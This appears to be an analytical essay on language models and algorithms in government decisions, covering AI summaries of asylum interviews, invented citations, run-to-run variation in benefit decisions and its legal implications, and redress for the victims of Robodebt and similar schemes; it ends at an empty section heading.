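Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% interval around the lower figure, 15%, runs from about 11% to 20%, below the later 22%. But the two checks applied different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that a summary can fail on only two of the later marking form's five criteria, usefulness and consistency. Leaving out the most important facts lowers the score for relevance, which cannot fail a summary by itself, so the 22% may not include every summary with a serious gap. On the other hand, the pilot may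 have accepted accurate summaries that the later reviewers would have failed as unhelpful.

Open Rights Group stresses that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000, drawn from the department's average monthly caseload. The real total may be much lower, since the tool went live only on 27 April.

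The small share matters a lot for the claimants. If the estimate of 70,000 is right and the sample was representative, the tool produced between 10,000 and 16,000 unfit summaries, and specialists saw at most 45 of them. The share has little effect on the precision of the estimated failure rate, because 203 random files give almost the same precision whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000.

Illingworth found that officials using the tool sent seven reports in four months to the inbox the department had set up for errors. Even if the tool produced only 7,000 summaries, a 15% failure rate would mean about 1,050 bad summaries, or 150 for every report. Some officials may have noticed a mistake and turned to the transcript without reporting it, and others presumably didn't notice the mistakes.

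The campaigners' claim that the summaries have "no quality assurance" is too strong, given the spot checks. But the department's routine check on decisions only checks whether the official considered all the documents, not whether the summary was accurate. The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summaries. In April 2026 the minister said specialists were still testing it. By August, the Electronic Immigration Network reports, another minister had confirmed that testing had stopped.

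### How a fluent summary hides an omission

A language model writes new text, whereas a search engine retrieves existing passages. Johari (2026) describes how language models compress complex testimony into schematic prose. The resulting text can mislead even when every sentence is accurate.

Suppose a woman says on page 6 of her transcript that the police held her for three days after a protest and then released her. On page 38, answering a question about her family, she says that officers came to her brother's house last month and asked where she was. The summary covers the protest, the arrest, the release and her journey to Britain, but leaves out the visit to her brother's house. It contains nothing false and seems complete, but it gives the impression that the police have lost interest in her.

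If the model had invented an arrest, an official who doubted it could search the transcript for it. But nothing in the summary would prompt the official to search for the brother it left out. Finding that omission requires reading the whole transcript closely, which is the work the tool is supposed to shorten.

Officials who follow the rules will reach page 38 anyway, but by then they may have a settled idea of the case and take the visit for a detail about the brother. No official whom the pilot's researchers interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

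Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, since someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping anything. Still, a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72, which is a large cut if officials were reading every page as carefully as before.

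A model may also leave out the facts that matter most. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* tested a local Llama 3.1 model and a topic-sorting program on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools missed cases that were developing in ways only a trained social worker would recognise, and practitioners said these were the cases they would have wanted help with. A newer model might do better, and asylum interviews differ from case notes, but a threat mentioned in passing seems to be the same kind of easily missed fact.

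An omission like this could be replicable or stochastic. If the model includes the visit to the brother in some runs, comparing two summaries could expose the gap, as two runs exposed 29 missed records in the GPT-5.4 screening test. If it always drops the visit because the subject came up under "family", a second summary would have the same gap. The spot-check figures don't show which is happening, because they count failed summaries, not how often the same interview produces a bad one. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the magazine WIRED it would retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, nobody will be able to rerun the 2026 interviews on the same model to find out.

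### What claimants and outsiders can find out

The woman in the example is the person most likely to notice that the visit is missing, but claimants don't see the summary. They can correct the record of their interview. In August 2026 a minister, Anna Turley, wrote that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

Outsiders have had to piece the rest together. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the 9% failure rate became news in 2025 after Foxglove, another campaign group, obtained documents under freedom of information law and shared them with a newspaper. Open Rights Group based its own investigation on answers to MPs' questions, two ministers' letters and six freedom of information responses.

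The Home Office has refused to release the instructions it gives the model. It also refused a request for more information about the pilot evaluation, and in June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld that refusal (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the department says it is completing entries retrospectively. The department plans no independent audit while the tools are, in its words, "still in early deployment and iteration".

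The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may carry out an inspection. A campaigner told WIRED that the Chief Inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspectorate had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

### Michigan's case reader and other US state tools

Michigan's health department uses AI to look for mistakes in its own food-aid decisions. Its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could manually review only a small number of cases. The AI system could ideally scan every case before benefits were paid and pick those most likely to contain a payment error. The department later told Michigan Advance that the system runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform that offers language models and other kinds of model. The system also uses software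 that copies figures from documents such as pay stubs, so a misread digit could enter a case before the AI scans it.

Staff use the AI reader to flag discrepancies and remain responsible for every decision, whereas MiDAS, Michigan's earlier unemployment system, could record fraud without any human involvement. Applicants learn that the department may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", a description that doesn't mention that AI may read their case.

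The department described its safeguards to Michigan Advance but gave no error rate. Its staff will notice false flags much more easily than missed discrepancies. When the reader flags a discrepancy that isn't there, a caseworker opens the file, compares it with the pay stub and sees the mistake, but a missed discrepancy gives caseworkers no reason to open the file. To measure those misses, the department would have to check a random sample of unflagged cases, as Britain's DWP does with low-scoring requests for advances.

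People the state wrongly refused may not benefit even if the tool works perfectly. Knezek described checking cases before payment, and a refused application leads to no payment. The department also links the tool to the new federal charges for payment errors, which don't count wrongful refusals.

Other states are giving AI different tasks. Axios reports that Florida's lawmakers have put an AI system for checking food-aid eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for an unemployment claim. Some states are introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Advocates told Axios that there was little evidence of safeguards.

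A chatbot's mistakes could be the hardest to find. If it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify and they never apply, the agency makes no decision that they could appeal or an auditor could sample.

### Invented citations are easy to check

In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and cited public health studies in the funding notices. Several counties and non-profit groups sued. Judge Christopher Cooper found that two of seven cited articles appeared to be entirely made up and three others were not in the journals named. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes him calling such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Cooper temporarily blocked the changes as probably arbitrary.

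Finding these errors didn't require access to a model, a second run, or a sample of other notices. Anyone can look up a journal issue and see that an article isn't there. The false reference stays in the published document whether or not the model would have invented the same article again. Checking whether a real study supports the claim made for it takes longer, because somebody has to read and understand the study.

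Because invented citations are easy to check, they can also be counted. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported in October that a list of suspected and confirmed British cases had reached 100. Anyone compiling a similar list of omissions from asylum summaries would need both the summaries and the transcripts, so invented citations are probably over-represented among the known errors of language models.

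### Has an invented fact led to a refusal?

In July 2026 a British judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that key government evidence did not exist, and that the woman said she had fled forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The judge's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which software produced the reference, if any did. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, WIRED did not report whether either of the department's asylum tools was involved.

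A Canadian refugee adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation in removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Mach reported in November (*Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, 2026) that the Federal Court held that the error undermined the decision. Language models often produce phantom citations, but people can also garble references, so the citation alone does not prove that the adjudicator used AI.

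No one seems to have publicly traced an invented fact in an individual refusal to a particular model's output yet. In both cases above, a court could look up the false reference. An invented detail about the claimant's own life would be harder to trace. The claimant could say it was false, but that wouldn't show that a model had invented it, because an official could also have misread the transcript.

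### Few harms, or few ways to see them

Language models have not yet caused a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. This may be because the tools have done little harm. They are new, officials are supposed to read the full evidence, and the pilot found no drop in decision quality. Or they may have done harm that nobody is in a position to see.

The spot checks rule out one version of the optimistic explanation, that the summary tool rarely makes mistakes. Officials may still catch nearly all of the mistakes when they read the transcript.

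The lack of known victims is weak evidence about how many wrongful refusals bad summaries have caused. Suppose that each such refusal has a 1 in 2,000 chance that somebody traces it to the summary, roughly the rate at which Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. The chance of no traced case would be 99.5% if there had been 10 such refusals, and still 61% if there had been 1,000.

Refused asylum seekers are probably much more likely to appeal than people with a benefit debt, but an appeal can correct a decision without revealing what caused the error. A judge who reads page 38 can accept the woman's claim without learning that there was a summary. Appeals have risen sharply, but that doesn't show that the tools caused the rise. Bot Mutiny also reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, and clearing a backlog can produce more refusals to appeal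 against.

The department was already poor at learning from its mistakes. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) found that asylum decisions had missed their quality targets for more than two years, and recommended sharing appeal results with the officials who make the first decisions. The inspectors gathered their evidence in 2025, before the summary tool's full rollout, so the tool can't explain most of those results. But when so many decisions already fall short, a few more caused by bad summaries would be hard to notice.

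The Home Office could start to separate the two explanations by checking whether officials relied on the faulty parts of the 45 failed summaries and whether any refusals in those claims were later overturned.

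## Is a decision that could have gone the other way a legal wrong?

A man with chronic fatigue applies for a disability benefit. He can cook a simple meal on some days but not others, and the legal test is whether he can do so reliably. The agency runs his file through a language model once. The model recommends refusal because he lives alone and feeds himself, and an official adopts the recommendation. If the agency had run the same file 100 times, about 40 runs would have recommended an award because he often goes without a hot meal. Suppose an experienced reviewer would accept the reasons for either recommendation.

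The man can't prove any of this from his letter, which gives one result and one set of reasons. If he could run the model himself, ten runs would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one award. But evidence that the model's results vary doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. He wouldn't need that evidence on appeal, because a tribunal conducting a merits review would decide for itself whether he can cook reliably. The danger is that he never appeals, because the letter doesn't show how close the decision was.

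### Was he treated unfairly?

Such a decision is arguably a legal wrong because an agency should treat like cases alike, and another claimant with an identical file could have received the benefit. The letter gives reasons why someone might refuse him, but the same facts supported an award in 40 runs out of 100. Only a random draw separated the two results, and chance is not a reason to refuse a claim. People object to deciding by chance even when both outcomes are lawful. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a defendant got 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state later barred Friess from judicial office.

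The agency could reply that human officials vary too, as the asylum judges in Miami did, so the man might have fared no better with a person. That is a good argument against going back to purely human decisions, but it doesn't show that he was treated fairly. The agency can also address a model's variation much more easily than variation among officials, since it can rerun a file in minutes.

A better reply is that some cases have more than one lawful answer. If the law gave officials discretion, for example over whether to make a hardship payment, both results could be correct and the man would have lost nothing he was entitled to. But his benefit depends on whether he can in fact cook reliably. If he can't, the refusal deprives him of money he is owed, even if the reasons for it were sensible.

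A consistent rule might also have treated him worse. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, make this argument about hiring and lending. One employer with an arbitrary preference does limited harm because the applicant can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, they all reject the same person. Creel and Hellman therefore object to the scale of the exclusion more than to its arbitrariness, and suggest picking at random among equally good models for each decision. Their work is among the sources in Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi's *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of 80 papers.

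If the man applied three times and got a fresh run each time, he would have a 78% chance of at least one award, compared with no chance under a fixed rule that resolved every doubtful case against the claimant. Consistent exclusion is also a greater danger in benefits than in hiring, because he has no other agency to try. However, Creel and Hellman discuss employers and lenders who can largely choose their own criteria, whereas a benefits agency has to apply criteria set by law. An award on the third attempt may not cover the months he has already lost, and people too ill or discouraged to reapply would get nothing. A fixed rule is also easier to challenge for everyone at once, for instance in a class action.

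So the man has a reasonable complaint, mainly about the agency's decision to rely on a single run in a close case. The same complaint would apply if the run had gone his way, though he would have no reason to make it.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A system's answer can depend on chance even if the system gives the same answer every time. This can happen because of multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models. Ganesh and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if they differ by less than a set margin on every chosen measure of performance. Which of these models an agency gets may depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed used in training. Once the developers freeze the model, the effects of those choices are permanent.

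Even comparing several models can miss the problem if they all learned from the same data. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) created a synthetic dataset in which half of the points had labels that were effectively coin tosses. When they trained 10,000 models on one sample of 8,000 points, the models still agreed about many of the coin-toss points. Training just 200 models, each on a different random draw from that sample, revealed much more of the disagreement.

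Two studies from 2026 show that the number of people this affects varies a lot. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Working from records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

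Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. So for the remaining 30% or so, two models disagreed roughly three times in ten, whereas two runs on the man's file would disagree 48% of the time. Most of the people the models disagreed about were close to the threshold. The models gave quite different weights to facts such as education and criminal history, so the agreement was not simply a result of near-identical formulas. But Singh and Castillo had required every model to treat groups similarly and never to raise a score for progress in prison, and they think these conditions may have increased agreement.

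Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found much more disagreement between models, but little sign that it affected decisions. They ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two models built the same way, one trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two, scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from.

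Among applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The officers apparently relied on the rest of the application. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the experiment can't rule out that a luckier score raised an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

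The admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the score was a rough guide that didn't recommend an outcome. An official who adopts a model's recommendation, as the official did in the man's case, passes all the variation on to the claimant. If that official had read the file as carefully as the admissions officers apparently did, the 40% might hardly have mattered.

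### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo propose resolving such disagreements by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produced, in line with the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with single models built without the search for fairer alternatives, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. In a group the size of the 2019 releases, about 200 fewer people would be wrongly rated as likely to reoffend, and about 75 more reoffenders would be missed. The policy would still identify more reoffenders than the tool now in use, which misses 84% of them.

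A benefits agency could copy this by running each file five times and paying if any run gave acceptable reasons for an award. The man would then have a 92% chance of success. But a claimant with a much weaker case, whose file produced an award in only 5% of runs, would have a 23% chance, and every extra run would increase it. Singh and Castillo's proposal is for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual, so it suits fraud penalties and benefit sanctions better than ordinary claims.

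*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a less mechanical approach, which judges such a rule by how far it accounts for the individual, how uncertain its result is for them and how much harm it could do. The man's case is very uncertain and losing the benefit could seriously harm him, so both factors favour a closer look before refusal.

Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, turn a similar idea into a procedure they call the "Golden Rule", in which automated approvals take effect and a human administrator reviews every refusal. Wisconsin's pandemic unemployment system worked much like this. If the reviewer looked at the evidence afresh, nobody would lose an award by bad luck alone, though some people would still get one by luck.

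### Reasons and rationality

Whether the man was treated unfairly is a different question from whether a court would find that the agency broke the law. Most of the relevant legal tests predate language models, and courts have had little chance to apply them to variation between runs.

The **duty to give reasons** mostly doesn't rule out such a decision. In English law, the House of Lords held in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) that reasons must be clear enough for the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did. They don't have to show that the opposite decision was impossible, so the man's letter would probably meet the standard.

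It might fail if the stated reasons were not the real ones. Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider a system that scores a disability claim by how closely its words resemble those of past successful claims, and then has a chatbot write the justification. They argue that agencies should not use such text, however plausible, to justify a decision reached on other grounds. The man's model wrote its reasons in the same run as its decision, so his case is less clear. But if his living alone was treated in some runs as evidence that he copes, and in others as evidence that nobody helps him, a court might doubt that this fact explained the result. Sheehy and Ng point out that people who can't discover the reasons for a decision can't ask a court to review it.

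In rationality review, a court asks whether a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Two opposite decisions can both pass this test. Evidence that 60% of runs reached a defensible refusal would help the agency. The principle of treating like cases alike adds little in English law. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a separate ground for overturning a public decision, though unequal treatment can be evidence of irrationality.

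The man would do better to challenge the agency's method. Courts can also find a decision irrational because of how the authority reached it, so he could argue that it was irrational to rely on one run without checking whether a second would give the same result. This argument would address the variation directly, but it is untested. Judges have already used rationality review against a fixed rule. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers whose Universal Credit fluctuated because two monthly pay packets sometimes fell within one assessment period. The claimants could show exactly when the rule would go wrong, which the man could not do.

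### Would the result have been the same anyway?

Even if the agency broke the law, the man might not get a remedy. Under a 2015 rule in England and Wales, the High Court must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The rule applies to judicial review, where a court examines whether a decision was lawful, but not to an ordinary benefits appeal.

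Here variation between runs helps the claimant. The agency can hardly say that another refusal was highly likely if the file produces an award in 40% of runs, though it would have a much better argument if the figure were 2%. With a deterministic system, the agency could rerun the file, get the same refusal and tell the court that nothing would have changed.

A court should be careful with such reruns, though, because it has to work out what would have happened if the agency had acted lawfully. If the unlawful step was letting a model decide without proper human consideration, another run repeats that step, and the court should instead consider what an official would have decided. If the man wins, the court will usually send the case back for a new decision. If the agency simply runs the model again, he still has a 60% chance of refusal.

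### The European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People subject to such decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right to an explanation in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

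The court suggested that an explanation could describe how far different personal data would have changed the result. The man's result could have changed even with the same data. An honest account of the procedure should arguably include this, but the court had no reason to consider random variation. The agency could also argue that the rule doesn't apply because an official made the decision. However, an earlier ruling treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it.

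The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers "high-risk" systems, including most that assess eligibility for public benefits, and applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. An agency could probably comply by explaining what the model did on the one run it used.

The Act's **accuracy duty** requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently in that respect. A model can meet this duty by being right equally often each month, even if its predictions for the same person change. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue for a stricter reading, based on the Act's requirement that developers document accuracy for "specific persons". In their view, a prediction about a person is not reliable if equally good models disagree on it. They propose reporting a conflict ratio,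 the share of models on the minority side, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The same calculation on repeated runs would give 0.4 for the man.

That would be a useful warning to an official, but it stretches the text. The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", which more naturally refers to kinds of people, and a developer can't know in advance who will apply. The researchers accept that some of their proposals go beyond current obligations.

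Under the **logging duty**, a high-risk system must automatically record events while it operates, and the organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A log can show what happened on the man's run, but not what would have happened on other runs. The Act doesn't expressly require the agency to record everything needed to repeat the man's run.

Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. So the man can't yet rely on either.

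France's Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, dealt with more of the problem in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, but not most of it. It allowed administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm under certain conditions. An authority can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This would rule out a fully automated version of the Dutch childcare model if the model adjusted itself unchecked. The ban doesn't apply to a language model with frozen weights, because such a model doesn't revise its rules between runs.

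The ruling also requires the authority to master the processing well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in the person's case. This requirement is a more promising basis for a challenge. An authority that can't explain why one run led to a refusal and another to an award might struggle to meet it, at least where no official takes part in the decision.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

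In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, because human decisions are not reliably better. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry performance standards, though Huq leaves much of the definition to later work. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese describes the underlying idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

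This right would not necessarily help the man. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay in the magazine Psyche, Huq explains that it is a right to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument rather than to receive a correct decision. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, for a model whose stated probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose the agency's model would recommend an award in 40% of runs on each of 1,000 files like the man's, and a perfectly informed tribunal would find that 400 of those claimants qualify. The model's probabilities would be exactly right, but if the agency acted on a single run for each file, it would wrongly refuse about 240 of the 400 and wrongly pay about 240 of the other 600.

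Huq's broader standard could cover this if regulators treated run-to-run stability as part of acceptable performance. He also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical or normative element, which might rule out letting them judge what counts as cooking "reliably". He wants reviews to examine the whole system, because individual appeals could even add errors if the people who complain most are not the ones with the best cases. Sheehy and Ng would give this job to a monitoring body, which could rerun thousands of files and discover that cases like the man's were almost as likely to go one way as the other, something he could not have learned from his letter.

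## Finding and repaying everyone affected

If a formula has wrongly refused thousands of people, the agency can in principle correct all their cases without waiting for anyone to complain. Suppose the agency admits that it should not have divided the £13,000 claimant's earnings by 52. Staff rerun the old formula on every stored claim to confirm that the formula, rather than something like a typing error, produced the recorded refusal. They then run a corrected formula on the same claims and pay each person the difference. Someone wrongly refused £90 a week for 40 weeks gets £3,600.

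To find and repay everyone affected, the agency needs the old formula, the information that staff originally entered, and the facts that the formula ignored. The ignored facts are often missing. If a formula uses only a yearly total, staff have little reason to record that a person's earnings stopped in September.

The gap matters less when the error created a debt. If an agency doesn't know what a person really earned, it can still cancel a debt it can't justify, but it can't calculate an unpaid benefit.

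### Robodebt's refunds

Carney counts 794,000 false debts that Robodebt raised against 526,000 people. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives almost the same total value as Carney, about $1.76 billion, but counts only about 433,000 people. The number of people affected is therefore uncertain even after a Royal Commission and two settlements.

Staff would have needed each person's earnings for every fortnight to recalculate the debts correctly. Before Robodebt, according to Victoria Legal Aid, officials got these figures from an employer or bank if the person couldn't supply them. Robodebt skipped that step, so the department often didn't have them. It cancelled the debts instead, which only required knowing which ones relied on averaging.

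The Robodebt refunds were fairly quick. In *Rewinding Robodebt*, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020) report that the government planned to refund $721 million to 373,000 people, about $1,900 each. They expected most of the money to arrive by November 2020, a year after the government stopped raising such debts. Beach puts the number of people who had paid something at about 381,000, so the planned refunds covered nearly all of them.

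But two groups got nothing. The first had debts from before 2015 that officials had calculated by averaging tax-office income. The agency said it mostly could not identify which debts outside the Robodebt programme relied on averaging, according to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database. The second group had answered Robodebt's letters with payslips or bank statements, so their debts did not rely on averaged tax data. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), this group made up about 202,000 of the 648,000 members of the class action, and many of their debts probably relied on income apportionment, which was also unlawful.

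### Compensation for other losses

A refund doesn't cover what people lost while they were without the money. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes people who took out loans or sold their cars to pay, and links at least two suicides to the scheme. A first settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain claimants, with legal costs included.

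The Royal Commission then published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Claimants used the documents to seek more compensation, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million. That brings the total cost to more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for most people who had paid an unlawful debt, with no evidence required, and $1,000 for others who can show a loss. An individual assessment can lead to a payment of up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness, among other things, but the last of these payments may not come until July 2028. Some bereaved partners and relatives can also claim. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate"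 for the suffering.

This time people had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, which the court later relaxed for some people who missed it. About 125,000 people registered, so at least 250,000 people who had paid an unlawful debt did not. Many of them could have received $1,750 without providing any documents. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

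### A pattern in place of a label

The department could list the debts that Robodebt had raised. The tribunal cases about those debts were not labelled, so it could find them only by looking for runs of identical fortnightly earnings, as Carney describes.

Someone who earned $26,000 between July and December and nothing afterwards would have a true record of 13 fortnights at about $2,000 followed by 13 at zero. Robodebt's version has 26 fortnights at exactly $1,000. The formula left a run of equal figures like this in every file, which became evidence of the error. It was not proof, because a steady wage produces the same pattern, but it was a reason to read the file more closely.

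The department could not feasibly repeat the search for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for a review, lost and gave up. Still, the search casts some doubt on the agency's reason for leaving out the older debts, because a similar search might have found many of them, though slowly.

### Five and a half million debts

Debts affected by income apportionment, the practice of spreading wages evenly over a pay period, are harder to identify. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and owed at some point by about 3 million people. These totals include every debt that staff may have calculated this way, and a sample suggested that they had used apportionment for about 63% of them. The error followed a consistent rule, but the average debt was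 19 years old, and only a manual review could show whether staff had used apportionment for a particular debt.

From November 2023, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, tried recalculating a sample. The results show how much can go wrong:

- Nothing in the computer system marked the affected cases, so staff had to open each record.
- Of 714 income records that relied on apportionment, only 457 (64%) came with enough evidence to recalculate.
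- Older paper files took 12 weeks to arrive from the archive, and staff could not find any for 20 cases.
- Checkers found mistakes in 194 of 506 recalculations, or 38%.

The missing evidence was often when people had earned their wages, which the old method had ignored. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2024) notes that records for old debts may show only when someone received their wages.

A completed recalculation took 1.5 to 4.5 hours on average, depending on the kind of case. At that pace, recalculating 5.5 million debts would take roughly 5,000 to 16,000 staff-years. Not every debt would need the full procedure, but the estimate also excludes time spent contacting employers. The Office of Impact Analysis (2025) likewise expected the work to occupy thousands of officials for many years.

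The median change from recalculating a debt was less than $100, and about a third of the recalculated debts went up, so Parliament retrospectively made the old calculations lawful and set up a scheme of fixed payments. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* lists payments of $200 for most debts under $2,000 (or the full amount for debts under $200), $400 for those up to $5,000 and $600 for anything larger. The agency only has to find that apportionment probably affected the debt and doesn't have to work out by how much.

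This is a sensible bargain for most people, since $200 is more than the typical error, but a bad one for anyone who lost thousands to apportionment. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that the bargain denies people proper consideration of their cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman worried about people the government had prosecuted over such debts, because neither the bill nor its official explanation dealt with wrongful prosecutions.

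The department also defended apportionment as reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". That is a poor argument, because few recipients could have noticed an error of under $100 that depended on a disputed reading of the law.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

| | Michigan's fraud findings | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Main payments | About $21 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, and billions of euros in total |
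| Time taken | Two years to review the findings, and over ten for the class action | Promised in December 2020, with claims for larger losses still open five years later |
| Who could miss out | People who had appealed and lost, because the review skipped their cases | Parents who did not apply by the end of 2023 |
| What money did not undo | Bankruptcies | Lost homes, broken relationships and children taken into care |

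Michigan's review was fast for the same reason as Robodebt's refunds: the agency rarely had to establish what anyone had earned.

The Dutch compensation scheme looked at how the tax authority had treated each parent, which meant reconstructing tens of thousands of files. Rerunning the risk model would not have identified the victims, because it would at best have shown whom the model selected, and the worst harm came from what officials did next. The flat €30,000 payment got money to people sooner, but it gave the same amount to a family that had lost €500 and one that had lost €25,000. Families with larger losses had to go through a much slower assessment.

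In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, a replicable error made it easier to return money that the state had taken, but helped much less in dealing with the consequences of taking it.

### What rerunning a language model can show

When a language model has made the mistakes, rerunning a file shows how often the model gives each result, but nobody can work out the error probability, p(x), without knowing the right answer. For example, the man with chronic fatigue is refused in 60 runs out of 100. If he can't cook reliably, p(x) is 0.6, and if he can, it is 0.4. Somebody has to decide his claim from scratch to find out which, and by then the agency knows what it owes him and no longer needs p(x).

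The agency may not be able to measure the 60% either. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, staff can only run his file on a different one. If the new model recommends an award in 95 runs out of 100, that is a useful second opinion on his claim, but it doesn't show how the old model treated files like his.

Nor is there likely to be a pattern to search for, since a language model's mistakes may differ from file to file.

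### Reopening every case

The safest way to find everyone affected is to decide all the cases again. In both world A and world B, an agency gets 2,000 of its 100,000 yearly decisions wrong. In world A, a formula always fails people with irregular earnings, so staff need to reopen only those 2,000 files. At an hour and a half each, this would take one person about two years. In world B, a language model has a 2% chance of getting any case wrong, so staff must reopen all 100,000 files, which would take one person about 94 years.

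The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they get 2% of cases wrong, reopening the 2,000 files in world A leaves about 40 errors. Reopening every file in world B leaves about 2,000, as many as before, though mostly affecting different people. Blanket review therefore helps only if the reviewers are much more accurate than the model, and the Australian trial suggests this is hard to achieve with old files.

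Rerunning the cases can narrow the search if the old model is still available. In world B, one rerun gives a different result for about 3,920 of the original decisions, including 1,960 of the wrong ones. If staff reopen only those files and also make errors 2% of the time, about 120 wrong decisions remain. This is a large improvement, but it depends on every error being a rare accident.

Reopening cases can also hurt the people it is meant to help, since some will turn out to have been paid too much. An agency could promise not to reduce anyone's benefit or increase their debt after a review. It would then pay more than the law requires, but fewer people would have reason to fear a review.

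### Paying for the chance of an error

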